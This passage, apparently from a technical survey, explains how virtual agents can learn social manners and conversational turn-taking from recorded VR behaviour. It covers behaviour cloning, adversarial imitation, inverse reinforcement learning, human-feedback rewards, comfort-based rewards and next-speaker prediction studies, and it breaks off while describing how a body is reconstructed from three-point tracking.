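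## Training an agent to imitate social behaviour

Even with a list of confirmed norms, an agent that has to cross a room needs a policy that picks its next small movement several times a second. A developer can train such a policy on recorded behaviour. For the systems described below, researchers collected the data themselves in laboratories, competitions and purpose-built virtual rooms. None of the systems learned from the logs of a public social VR platform, so they are indirect evidence of what an agent could learn from such logs.

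### Preparing the log

The developer first has to put everyone's recordings on the same clock, because a headset shows its wearer's own movements almost at once and other people's after a delay. Inamura and Mizuchi (2020), in *SIGVERSE*, measured a delay of about 70 milliseconds on a platform they had built for recording people with virtual robots. The delay was about the same whether two, four or eight computers took part. They were all in one place, so delays over the internet would probably be longer.

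With a delay of 70 milliseconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second appears about 10 centimetres behind their true position to a person facing them. A policy should learn from what people could see when they acted, so the developer needs to pair each action with the delayed scene in that person's headset, which may differ from the server's version.

SIGVerse lets people log in from anywhere and meet a virtual robot that runs the same control software as a physical one. It records their movements, their conversation and the objects they handle. At a 2018 competition in Tokyo, virtual robots told people in headsets which object to fetch and where to put it. Another team recorded people washing virtual dishes, and a physical robot then imitated the task. But Inamura and Mizuchi reported that the platform still had no agent that could act without a human user. They had solved much of the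 problem of collecting social data but hadn't yet used the data to teach an agent manners.

The next step is to express positions relative to the agent. A log gives coordinates measured from a fixed point in the virtual world. A person at (10, 4) facing a partner at (10, 5.2) has that partner 1.2 metres straight ahead. The same is true if the pair stand at (210, 54) and (210, 55.2) in another room, so the policy should treat the two scenes alike. Software subtracts the agent's position from everyone else's and rotates the result to match the direction the agent faces. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) includes relative positions of nearby obstacles in its standard example of what to record with each action.

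This step made a large difference for Dobre, Gillies and Pan in *Immersive machine learning for social attitude detection in virtual reality narrative games* (2022). They worked with two game studios that wanted characters to respond to a player's attention. Thirteen people in headsets listened to a virtual woman talk about her family, in three sessions of about five minutes each. An annotator watched replays in VR and marked when each listener seemed socially engaged. A program then learned to reproduce the marks.

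One version of the program received raw positions and rotations. Another received a few derived measurements, such as the distance to the woman, the angle between the two heads and the speed of the listener's head. The version given derived measurements agreed with the annotator 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the version given raw data.

The raw version did badly mainly because the researchers had moved the woman to a different spot for seven of the participants. In an average session with her in the new spot, the annotator marked just under two minutes as engaged. The derived version recognised 90 of those seconds. The raw version recognised only six, even though its training data always included some sessions from both layouts. With far more people and positions, a program might learn the conversion itself, but Dobre and colleagues considered that too expensive for a game studio.

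Their program detects engagement but doesn't move a character, so it is evidence about which inputs to use, not about learned manners. A developer training movement should also keep the relative positions of walls and furniture as inputs. Otherwise the policy can't distinguish someone who chose not to step back from someone who had no room to.

### Choosing the action

A log records where a user's head moved, but the developer decides what counts as one action. An action could be as small as the next tenth of a second of movement or as large as "join that group". An agent trained on small actions can reproduce the way a newcomer hangs back for a moment before joining, while large actions make it easier to learn what people were trying to do.

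*Virtual Institutions*, by Bogdanovych, Simoff and Esteva, combines imitation with formal rules in a design that goes back to Bogdanovych's 2007 thesis. Each user of the virtual world shares an avatar with a software agent, which watches while the user steers and can later take over. The formal rules define people's roles, what they may do in each room and what obligations their actions create. The software checks institutional actions, such as entering a trading room, against these rules, but it doesn't need to check visual actions, such as the route someone takes across the floor.

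The agent uses the user's behaviour to build a graph of institutional actions and their probabilities, and stores the recorded movements on the links between actions. The user can then type "Do:" followed by an institutional action. The agent finds that action in the graph and follows the most probable path to it.

The rules give the agent context that a movement log lacks, such as whether a person is in a room to register or to trade. But the software enforces those rules, so a user who obeys them isn't necessarily being polite. Manners would have to come from the visual actions, which the agent mostly replays. Bogdanovych and colleagues report no experiments, so their work doesn't show whether the resulting behaviour seemed natural.

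In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group trained agents to learn from people in a virtual playroom. The group chose small actions for the agents, which used the same controls as the human players, a mouse and a few keys, and acted 15 times a second. The agent in a successor paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), made eight movements in a row before looking again, so it received a new view just under four times a second. This improved the agent, though the team wasn't sure why.

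The later agent also decided separately whether to act. People in its training recordings were idle 69% of the time, so a policy that never moved would match most recorded moments. Listeners in a group conversation also stand fairly still, so a developer who only counted correct predictions might end up with an agent that never moves.

For a headset log, the developer also has to decide how to handle teleports. A virtual character could learn them as a separate action, but for a robot the developer would have to leave out both the teleports and the approach distances that follow them.

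### Holding back whole groups

Before training, the developer sets some recordings aside to test the policy on behaviour it hasn't seen. At 30 samples a second, neighbouring moments are nearly identical, so a policy tested on randomly chosen individual moments could do well by memorising near-copies in the training data.

Holding back whole sessions is better, but the same person can still appear in both the training and test data. Dobre and colleagues shuffled their 38 sessions and divided them into three parts, training on two and testing on the third. If a participant had three sessions and one was used for testing, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the other two was used for training. The 83% agreement may therefore be partly due to training and testing on the same people, and it could be lower for people who weren't in the training data.

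For group conversation, a developer should split the data by group, not just by person. If five members of a discussion group are in the training data and the sixth is in the test data, the policy has already learned from the conversation that the sixth person was responding to. With recordings like the Stanford students', this means holding back entire groups for all eight weeks. If the agent will meet a new community, the test data should include at least one whole community.

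### Copying the recorded actions

Behaviour cloning adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. It maximises:

J(θ) = average over recordings of Σₜ ln π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

The symbol θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy, and t counts the time steps. At step t, aₜ is the action the person took, and o₁ to oₜ are the observations up to then. Given those observations, the policy assigns that action a probability of π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ). Taking the natural logarithm, ln, turns the product of these probabilities over the recording into a sum, written Σₜ.

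*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as imitating "proficient agents", but the formula has no term for proficiency. Training therefore gives the same weight to a newcomer bumping into someone as to a regular user walking around them, and to abuse unless somebody removes it from the data. Behaviour cloning also assumes that the observations include whatever the person was responding to. If people stepped aside because they heard footsteps, but the log has no sound, the policy has to link stepping aside to something else.

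Training on squared error, which gave two groups a compromise distance that suited neither, can also go wrong when every demonstrator is polite. Suppose that people walking towards a stranger always leave 0.8 metres to one side. Half pass on the left, at −0.8, and half on the right, at +0.8. A policy that outputs a single sideways position y, and that a developer trains on squared error, has an average error of:

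0.5 × (y + 0.8)² + 0.5 × (y − 0.8)² = y² + 0.64

The error is smallest at y = 0, so the policy steers the agent straight at the stranger. Always passing on the left would be polite, but its average error is 1.28, twice the error at y = 0. More data won't help, because the recordings already describe people's behaviour exactly.

This happens because the policy has a single output. Training on squared error is equivalent to behaviour cloning with a policy that can express only one bell curve of fixed width, and that curve fits best when centred in the middle. A policy that can predict several outcomes avoids the problem. If it gives separate probabilities to "left", "straight on" and "right", then J(θ) is highest at 50%, 0% and 50%, and the agent picks one of the two sides at random. The playroom agents chose their movements this way, from sets of small bins.

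Picking at random also causes a problem if the agent picks again at every step. Suppose it makes 15 choices in the last second before it reaches the stranger, and each moves it about 5 centimetres to the left or right. Most of these choices cancel out, so the agent typically ends up about 20 centimetres off the line, which isn't enough to avoid the stranger.

Once the agent has chosen a side on which to pass a stranger, it has to keep to that side. It can do so if its observations include its own recent movement, because people in the log who had started to the left kept going left. The developer can also have the policy choose a longer stretch of movement at once, as the 2021 playroom agent did. The log may also contain the cue that people used to choose a side. If people pass on the left whenever the stranger drifts to the right, a policy that can observe the drift has only one likely outcome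 to predict.

### How small errors grow

A cloned policy learns only from situations that people got themselves into. When it makes a mistake, it ends up in a slightly different situation, where it has less training data and is more likely to make another mistake, a problem called compounding error.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. If it always recovers immediately, it is in error for about one step in 100. If it never recovers, it is in error for about 37 of the first 100 steps and 114 of the first 200. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the general result that total error can grow with the square of the episode's length, rather than in proportion to the length as it would if mistakes were isolated.

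Errors can be worse for continuous actions, such as the exact speed and direction of a step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that they can grow exponentially, even in a system that is stable by itself. If each step magnified a deviation by 10%, one centimetre would become 17 centimetres after 30 steps and more than a metre after 50, which takes less than four seconds at 15 steps a second.

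Theory also suggests remedies. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this growth in errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two practical measures. Action chunking means committing to several actions at once, and exploratory data collection means deliberately taking demonstrators into situations they would normally avoid. Both papers deal with control systems in general, not with agents surrounded by people who react to them.

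Those reactions can turn a constant error into a growing one. Suppose a person likes to talk at 1.2 metres and a cloned agent has learned 1.0. The agent would stop 20 centimetres too close to a statue and stay there, but a person steps back. If each corrects half the difference between the actual distance and their preferred one every second, they settle at 1.1 metres, with the agent advancing and the person retreating at 5 centimetres a second. After a minute, the agent has followed the person three metres across the room.

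The log probably contains few examples of a person continuing to approach someone who is backing away, because people usually notice the retreat. The policy therefore has little data from which to learn how to stop. Replaying old recordings wouldn't reveal the fault, because the people in them can't back away from an agent that wasn't present when they were recorded.

People can also compensate for an agent's errors. The 2020 playroom agent did slightly better with live partners than with recorded ones (59% against 57%), and the team thought this might be because live partners moved out of its way. An agent that finishes a task because people make room for it hasn't learned to share space.

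### Letting the agent practise

Adversarial imitation lets the agent act during training, so that it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. A second program, the classifier, receives examples of human behaviour and of the agent's behaviour, and learns to tell them apart. The agent earns a reward for behaviour that the classifier takes for human. In the usual form, the classifier minimises:

L(φ) = −E_human[ln D_φ(s, a)] − E_agent[ln(1 − D_φ(s, a))]

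Here φ stands for the classifier's adjustable numbers, s for a situation and a for the action taken in it. D_φ(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the pair came from a human. E_human and E_agent are averages over human and agent behaviour, respectively. The agent's reward at each step is −ln(1 − D_φ(s, a)), which increases with D_φ(s, a).

In the passing example, people never walk straight at the stranger. Once the classifier has learned this, D and the reward are both close to 0 when the agent walks straight at the stranger. If people pass on the left twice as often as the agent does, the best possible D for passing on the left is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10, so the agent learns to pass on the left more often. When the agent passes on each side as often as people do, D is 1/2 and the reward is 0.69 on both sides.

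The method treats the recorded mix of behaviour, including mistakes, as the right target. If 3% of people in the log barge through, an agent that matches them perfectly will barge through 3% of the time. The classifier can also rely on irrelevant clues. With a headset log, for example, it might identify humans by the slight tremor of their hands, and the agent would then be rewarded for trembling.

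Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour, assumes that the probability of a person taking a path τ is:

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z

The features f(τ) are quantities the developer chooses to measure, such as the length of a detour or the time spent close to a stranger. The weights w express how much people like or dislike each feature, and w · f(τ) is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Z is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training finds the weights that make the recorded paths most probable, and the agent then uses those weights to plan its own paths.

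Suppose that of 100 people, 48 pass the stranger on the left, 48 pass on the right and 4 brush straight past. Going round adds one unit of detour, and going straight adds one unit of crowding. Each side is 12 times as common as the middle, so the penalty for a unit of crowding must exceed the penalty for a unit of detour by ln 12, or about 2.5. The method scores whole paths and gives both sides the same score, so it doesn't average them into a path down the middle.

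These data determine only the difference between the two weights. The weights could be 3 for crowding and 0.5 for detours, or 10 for crowding and 7.5 for detours. To tell these possibilities apart, the developer needs recordings in which the detours have different lengths.

The method assumes demonstrators mostly choose well by their own standards and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It also assumes they all have the same weights, unless the developer fits separate ones, and that the developer's features include everything they cared about. If people were keeping out of the sun and the features don't include sunlight, the method will attribute their behaviour to some other preference.

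### From the playroom to human feedback

The playroom work is the largest test of these methods with recordings of people interacting in a virtual world. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* collected recordings of 610,608 short episodes, roughly two years of interaction in total. One player explored a room with toys and furniture and typed an instruction or question, such as a request to lift something. The other player carried it out or answered. Agents learned both roles from these recordings, and human raters watched videos of the agents responding.

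| Training method | Responses that raters judged successful |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning alone | 20% |
| Plus extra training to link words with what is in view | 37% |
| Plus adversarial imitation | 47% |
| Plus practice with replayed human instructions | 57% |

Human players succeeded more than 90% of the time. Adversarial imitation improved on cloning but couldn't replace it. In a simpler test, putting a named object on a bed, an agent trained adversarially without cloning learned nothing. Similarly, when Dobre and colleagues left out the initial stage of behaviour cloning, their best program's agreement with the annotator fell from 83% to 32%. An untrained agent's behaviour is probably so unlike a person's that the classifier's rewards don't help it improve.

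The team also found that an agent's accuracy at predicting recorded human actions was a poor indicator of its success with people. Agents that had practised adversarially predicted those actions less accurately than purely cloned agents but did better at the tasks. For the 2021 agent, stopping training when prediction error on held-out recordings was lowest always gave worse results with people than continuing. That agent succeeded more than 70% of the time with live partners, about three quarters of the human rate. Developers therefore have to test versions of a policy with people before choosing between them.

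*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) added people's judgements. Raters watched recorded episodes and marked moments when the agent made progress or went wrong, producing about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes. The researchers asked for marks within one episode because two free-form interactions are often too different to compare.

A reward model then learned to give each moment t a score U(t). For an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, it estimates the probability that a rater would mark the change as progress:

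P(progress) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(t₂) − U(t₁))))

If the score U rises by 2, the probability is about 88%, and if U doesn't change, it is 50%. The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, and training combined this reward with further behaviour cloning. The new agent succeeded in 89% of live interactions, which is 93% of the human success rate.

This is good evidence that feedback can correct what imitation gets wrong, but the raters were marking progress towards an instructed goal and were not asked whether the agent had stood too close. Raters could use the same interface to mark crowding or interrupting. A developer might also treat the sanctions in a log as negative marks, although many people who object to something never show it.

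The agent practised mostly against replays of human players, which the team acknowledged can't respond to the agent, for instance by answering a question. Replays are therefore a weak way to practise manners, which depend on other people's responses. The team also had a second person watch some live sessions, take over the agent's avatar when it was failing, and then hand it back. This technique seems more promising because, if used to teach social behaviour, it could record how people recover after standing too close, which ordinary logs rarely include.

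DeepMind has since moved on to commercial games. *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on the company's Gemini model that talks with users and acts in many 3D worlds. The agent comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor, and it can teach itself new skills in an unfamiliar world using tasks and rewards from Gemini. In principle, Gemini could also reward good manners, but language models might not judge social norms reliably, since those that Li and colleagues tested in simulated cafés and shops often failed to learn a local norm.

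Other recent work on learning from virtual worlds also focuses on skill. General Intuition trains agents on video game clips, and *Learning to Stack* (2026) uses virtual reality demonstrations to teach a robot to stack cubes. This task avoids the problem of a partner who reacts to the robot.

### Writing comfort into the reward

A developer can also skip imitation and write down what makes people uncomfortable. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, did this for an agent that walks past people. They took a formula for discomfort from earlier behavioural experiments and put it into the reward, and the agent then learned its routes by trial and error. At each step of 45 centimetres, the reward is:

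reward = progress − 1 − 0.5 × discomfort

Progress is the distance gained towards the goal, measured in steps, and the 1 is the energy the step uses. (The printed equation adds the discomfort term, but the accompanying text treats it as a penalty.) The agent also gets 500 points for arriving and loses 500 if it leaves the area or takes too long. For each person nearby, the discomfort is:

discomfort = the smaller of 1 and (I_agent × I_person) / (10.18 × d²)

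Here d is the distance between the two, and each I measures how strongly one affects the other. Each I combines a constant, a term for body width, and a term that is largest when the other is straight ahead and zero when they are to the side or behind.

With the published values and distances in metres, an agent facing a person causes a discomfort of 0.23 from one metre in front and 0.16 from one metre behind. Discomfort rises to 0.92 at half a metre in front and reaches its maximum of 1 at about 48 centimetres, close to the edge of Hall's intimate zone.

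The number 0.5 determines how much discomfort counts relative to effort. An extra step carries a penalty of 1 and a step at maximum discomfort a penalty of 0.5, so a one-step detour is worthwhile only if it avoids more than two steps' worth of maximum discomfort. When Kou and colleagues set the number to 0, the agent took the shortest path, and at 2 it became overcautious. A developer can read and change this number directly, whereas a cloned policy has no single setting for politeness.

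Thirty students and staff, aged 18 to 29, then stood in a virtual room as an agent walked past them. They rated their comfort from 1 to 5 in 49 scenes with one or three people standing still. The new agent averaged 4.21, 1.12 points above the better of two older rule-based methods. In a separate simulation of 42 scenes, the new agent passed in front of a person five times, compared with 23 times without the term for facing direction.

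This is strong evidence that the formula improves on those older rules. It doesn't show that a written formula beats imitation, because Kou and colleagues didn't compare their agent with one that had learned from recordings. The people in the scenes also stood still while the agent followed a path computed in advance, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would follow someone who backs away.

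The formula also leaves out local custom. When a stranger stands straight ahead, facing the agent, passing on either side causes equal discomfort, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. In a community where everyone keeps left, it might always pass on the right. A cloned policy would pick up the custom from the log, along with the community's bad habits. A developer could use both methods, cloning the community's behaviour and subtracting a penalty for discomfort, much as the playroom team combined cloning with a learned reward. The penalty would discourage crowding even where it is common in the log, but someone would still have to decide how much closeness to penalise in a community that likes to stand close.

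## Learning when to speak

A policy for walking politely past people cannot decide when to talk. In a group conversation, a person has to start speaking late enough to avoid interrupting but soon enough not to lose the chance. People judge this timing within fractions of a second, using cues that a headset may delay or leave out.

### How people take turns

*Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) sets out the standard account of turn-taking, a small set of rules dating from 1974. The rules apply whenever a speaker reaches a point where the turn could end. If the speaker has picked someone, by name or by looking at them, that person should speak. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on.

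The typical gap between one speaker and the next is about 200 milliseconds. Preparing even one word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so listeners must start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. *Timing in Conversation* gives the example of a café customer who knows it is time to order as soon as the barista says "What can …?"

According to Levinson and Torreira, an unqualified "yes" becomes less likely once the gap before an answer passes 300 milliseconds, and gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers. In one recorded phone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence, and answered himself, "Probably not." Many spoken-dialogue systems wait for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds of silence before they reply. A wait that long can seem reluctant in a conversation between two people, and in a group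 somebody else will usually have started speaking by then.

The typical gap also depends on the community. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages and found the same basic pattern in all of them. The average gap before answering a yes-or-no question was 208 milliseconds, but it ranged from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, as *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports. A later study of 24 languages found an average gap between turns of 59 milliseconds, according to *Human turn-taking development*. In Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, about half of the silences in conversation lasted more than 0.9 seconds and the average gap between question and answer was 0.75 seconds, though *Expanded transition spaces* urges caution in comparing these figures with the others. An agent that learned its timing from Japanese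 speakers would probably keep interrupting Garrwa speakers.

Overlap is common too, and much of it is harmless. Levinson and Torreira found that overlaps were mostly very short and took up less than 5% of the speech they analysed. In free discussions among three Japanese speakers, however, two or more people were talking at once 32% of the time. When one person talked and the other two mainly listened, the figure was still 21%, largely because of the listeners' murmurs of agreement, which researchers call backchannels. An agent therefore needs to be able to keep talking when it hears a backchannel.

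Listeners can tell that a turn is ending from its grammar, its final syllables, a drop in pitch or loudness, or a hand gesture coming to rest. Speakers tend to look away and back again, while listeners look at the speaker for longer. Researchers have had trouble showing that speakers signal listeners to take over by looking back at them, but people answer faster when the questioner is looking at them. Body orientation can affect whether people feel addressed, and researchers have also used breathing and mouth movements to predict who will speak.

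### What happens to these cues in a headset

Social VR transmits a person's voice and their head and hand movements. The Stanford students had no eye tracking or facial expressions, so they couldn't see a classmate's glance or parted lips. A microphone may pick up a sharp breath, but other users can't see the person's shoulders rise.

Any signals that do get through arrive late. Suppose voices take 70 milliseconds to travel, the delay that Inamura and Mizuchi measured for movements on SIGVerse. If a listener replies 200 milliseconds after hearing a question end, which is the usual timing, the questioner waits 340 milliseconds because the question and the answer each take 70 to arrive. That is long enough to suggest a slight reluctance that the listener doesn't feel. The gap would be 200 milliseconds in a log from the listener's computer and 340 in one from the questioner's, so a developer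 needs to know which computer made the recording before training an agent on its timing.

### Predicting turns in a virtual classroom

Wang and colleagues tested whether the remaining cues are enough to predict turns. They used recordings of 77 sessions (1,660 minutes) from 100 students in 26 groups. Every student had agreed to let researchers use them. Thirty-five sessions had three participants and the other 42 had four. No teacher was present, and the tasks were open-ended, such as designing a meditation room together.

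The students changed speakers 11,158 times, and in 29% of those changes the new speaker started before the old one had finished. Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers on three tasks:

- whether the next person to speak after a pause would be someone new or the previous speaker going on;
- which listener would speak next, when the speaker was about to change;
- whether a listener was about to speak now, as opposed to at a moment 2 to 12 seconds earlier.

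For each task, the classifier received measurements from the second just before someone spoke. For the third task's counterexamples, the measurements came from an earlier second. The measurements covered how the listener and previous speaker moved their heads and hands, the distances between people, and who was facing whom. The classifier also received the order of the last ten speakers, the time since the listener last spoke, the group's size and personality scores from a questionnaire.

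Gradient boosting did best of the four kinds of classifier that Wang and colleagues tried. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the listener has spoken in the last ten seconds. Training builds the trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones.

Each score is an AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of what it should detect above a random counterexample. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

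| Test data | Will the speaker change? | Who is next? | Is it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sessions | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| New groups | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| New weeks, with new activities | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Final week, after training on the first three | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The classifier's scores hardly fell for groups or activities that were missing from the training data, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the habits of particular students. But no test combined a new group with a new activity, and an agent in a hospital would face both at once. All the students also came from one course on one platform.

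### What the predictions relied on

The time since a listener last spoke mattered a great deal, with recent speakers more likely to speak again. The order of earlier speakers also helped with prediction, especially of who would speak next. A listener was more likely to take over when the rest of the group was facing them and had turned away from the previous speaker.

Small movements helped too. Listeners often moved their heads up and down just before speaking, as in a nod, or raised their heads or left hands. Raising the left hand may have little to do with manners, since Wang and colleagues suggest that students did it to reach the platform's menu or audio button. A robot that relied on this gesture would usually fail to notice when people wanted to speak.

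The listener's personality was another important input, and extraverts were more likely to speak next. The personality scores came from a ten-item questionnaire that the students had filled in, and a robot meeting a stranger would not have them. It could estimate extraversion from how much the person talks, but the speaking history already includes that information. A developer would have to retrain the classifier without the scores to find out how much worse it performs.

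Half of the head and hand measurements come from the listener who may be about to speak, which is a problem for an agent that uses the classifier when deciding whether to speak. A student who nods and lifts a hand has already decided to say something, and the classifier detects the preparation. An agent can't use its own movements to find out whether it has something to say. The classifier is more useful for detecting that somebody else is about to speak, so that the agent can wait.

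### Comparing the VR study with other predictors

Wang and colleagues also predicted which member of the group would speak next, including the person who had just spoken. The classifier was right 65% of the time in groups of three and 59% in groups of four, or 62% overall. Random guessing would be right 33% and 25% of the time, but a fairer baseline is to always predict that the last speaker will continue. Based on the study's counts, that would be right about 51% of the time, so the tracking and questionnaire data improved accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

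A predictor that uses only sound made a smaller gain with less data. For *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2025) recorded 288 minutes of Japanese conversation in 18 groups of three people sitting in a circle. Their model uses the audio from each person's microphone to predict who will be talking over the next 0.6 seconds. In free discussion it predicted the next speaker correctly 62.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the last-speaker rule. The results of the two studies suggest that neither approach is close to solving the problem. They don't prove that tracking people's bodies helps, because the studies differ in language, group size and the pauses they counted.

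People aren't very good at predicting the next speaker either. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched recordings of four-person meetings, which were paused after each utterance so they could guess who would speak next. When the speaker changed, they scored about 60 out of 100 on a measure that rewards naming the right person and penalises naming too many. A language model that read only the transcript did better. The viewers weren't native English speakers and weren't taking part in the meetings, so the participants might have done better.

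The words, which Wang and colleagues didn't use, made a large difference. Without the earlier conversation, the score of the language model Qwen3-14B fell from 51 to 37 on the full set of meetings. Adding labels for where the speaker was looking raised it to 68. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, received the video itself but seemed to make little use of it, and labels improved its score too. A virtual world's log already contains each person's head direction, so it can supply something close to these labels without video analysis. Combining head direction with a transcript looks like the most promising next step, although head direction is a rougher guide than the gaze labels in these meetings.

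### Working out who is being addressed

An agent also has to know whether a question is meant for it. For *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) used a language model to help write 40 artificial conversations, each between two people and an agent in a virtual room. Some remarks were deliberately ambiguous, such as "What time does that place close?" Given only the words, one language model was right about whether to answer 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers added a line of text identifying whom the speaker was facing, the model was right 99.5% of the time.

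On other ambiguous turns, the speaker faced one listener but was addressing the other. The same model's accuracy fell from 55% to 9% on these turns because it nearly always followed the direction of the head. Al-Ratrout and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but the words gave almost no other clue, and a human listener might well make the same mistake. The result matters more in rooms where people have something to look at. A student who asks the agent a question while studying a whiteboard isn't facing anybody, and an agent that relied on head direction might never answer.

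### From predicting a turn to taking one

An agent can score well on the timing task and still interrupt often. The students changed speakers about 6.7 times a minute, so each started a turn roughly twice a minute. Suppose an agent checks once a second whether to speak, and two of the 60 checks each minute fall at a good moment. An AUC of 0.72 is roughly what a classifier would score if it recognised 66% of the good moments and wrongly flagged 34% of the others. The agent would start at a good moment about 1.3 times a minute and at a bad one about 20 times. A stricter threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the agent would miss more good moments. The published score doesn't reflect this problem because the test contained equal numbers of good and bad moments.

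The prediction also comes too late. The classifier uses the second just before somebody starts speaking, but a person would start planning a reply at least 600 milliseconds before speaking. An agent that needs time to compose its words would have to make the same prediction from earlier, weaker signs.

Wang and colleagues didn't put their classifier into an agent. Tests of models that do speak show how hard it is for them to stay silent when they should. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) played artificial conversations among three or four people to eight publicly downloadable speech models that can listen while they talk. The models received only the audio and had to answer when addressed and otherwise stay silent. One model, PersonaPlex, stayed silent in only 840 of the 20,360 stretches that called for silence (4%).

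MiniCPM-o 4.5 did much better. When someone addressed it by name, it began to reply 95% of the time, and it stayed quiet in 93% of the stretches where it should have. But only 45% of its answers were correct. If it was already answering when a person settled the question, it stopped and stayed quiet in only 56% of cases. These conversations were disembodied, so the results don't show how the models would use cues such as a turned head, which a virtual world could help test. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a written transcript, it responded to 95% of requests that used the assistant's name but only 30% of those where it had to infer that it was being addressed.

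Robot designers often avoid the problem by dividing it up. The system in *HiBRIDGE* (2026) first decides whether the robot should speak, then chooses whom to address and what kind of remark to make, and then has a language model write the words. A developer could train the first step on a virtual world's log, provided the log also includes the moments when people chose to say nothing. The robots in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) don't yet handle group turn-taking by themselves. People talked to ERICA one at a time, and T-AUTO spoke only when a human operator told it to.

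Once an agent speaks, it changes the conversation it is trying to predict. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes research in which groups talking to the robot Pepper adjusted their words and timing to suit its limited hearing, a style the researchers called "robot speak". The agent's gaze has an effect too. *Social Interactions in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Dobre, 2023) found that people in two-person conversations shifted their gaze towards and away from their partner more often when the partner was looking at them. Logs of people talking only to each other don't show anyone adjusting to a machine, so the agent's mistakes can compound, as they do for a cloned policy that controls movement. If the agent pauses for too long, people start to leave longer gaps for it, and the timing it learned no longer fits.

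### Copying who gets talked over

A model that accurately predicts who speaks next also learns who rarely gets a turn. Suppose that in a group of three, Dan takes 70 of every 100 turns, and Eve and Finn take 15 each. A model that always predicts Dan is right 70% of the time. An agent that uses this model to decide whom to wait for will keep waiting for Dan, even when Eve is trying to speak.

Cloning human behaviour causes a worse problem when two people start talking at once. Suppose the log has 20 such clashes between Dan and Eve and 20 between Dan and Finn, and Dan keeps talking in 18 of each. Eve and Finn clash four times, and each keeps talking twice. When the agent clashes with Dan, it has only Eve and Finn to copy. They gave way to him in 36 of 40 clashes, so the agent will give way 90% of the time. When it clashes with Eve, most of its examples come from Dan. Her opponents kept talking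 in 20 of 24 clashes, so the agent will talk over her 83% of the time. It has learned to defer to Dan and talk over Eve, even if nobody in the group thinks that is right.

The usual ways of preparing the data can hide this. The labelling scheme that Wang and colleagues used counts any speech that starts and stops while another person holds the floor as a backchannel. If Eve begins an objection and gives up because Dan keeps talking, her attempt gets the same label as an encouraging murmur, and the three prediction tasks leave it out. If Dan cuts in before she has finished and carries on after she stops, it counts as an ordinary change of speaker with some overlap.

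Next-speaker predictions also tend to be less accurate when people take part more evenly, though Fukuda and colleagues found only a weak link. In an example they print, a language model predicting the next speaker wrote that one participant "might have an opinion but hasn't been active", and then named two others. That prediction is sensible, but a virtual moderator that used it to decide whom to invite to speak would leave the quiet person out again.

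A developer can look for people who are being talked over by counting in a log how often each person starts to speak and how often they get to finish. Someone who often starts but seldom finishes is probably being talked over, while someone who rarely starts may be happy to listen. The agent could then stop talking whenever a person who is often cut off begins to speak, or turn towards them during a pause. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) cites earlier research in which facilitating agents with bodies led to more balanced turn-taking than those without.

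But equal shares aren't always the right target. Elmers and colleagues also recorded groups in which one person talked and the other two had agreed to listen. In those groups, the last-speaker rule was right 81% of the time. An agent that kept inviting the listeners to speak would have spoiled the story. The log of that conversation might look much like the log of Dan's group, so the developer would have to ask Eve and Finn whether they had wanted to say more.

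## Learning gestures and touch

An agent that has learned when to speak must also learn how to use its hands. People move their hands in time with their speech, usually without planning to, and an agent needs hours of detailed hand motion data matched with audio to learn these movements. People also make gestures with an agreed meaning, such as a wave, and to use one, an agent has to know what it means to people in the community. People touch one another too, and before an agent touches someone, it has to know whether that person would mind.

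### Rebuilding a body from three points

Three-point tracking gives 18 numbers at each moment, but an animated body with 20 joints, each turning about three axes, needs 60. Software has to supply the rest, starting with what it can calculate from geometry.

It places the neck a fixed distance below the headset, guesses which way the chest faces from the head and hands, and puts a shoulder on each side. The bones of the arm have fixed lengths, so the distance d from shoulder to wrist determines how far the elbow bends. If the upper arm has length a and the forearm length b:

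cos(elbow angle) = (a² + b² − d²) / 2ab

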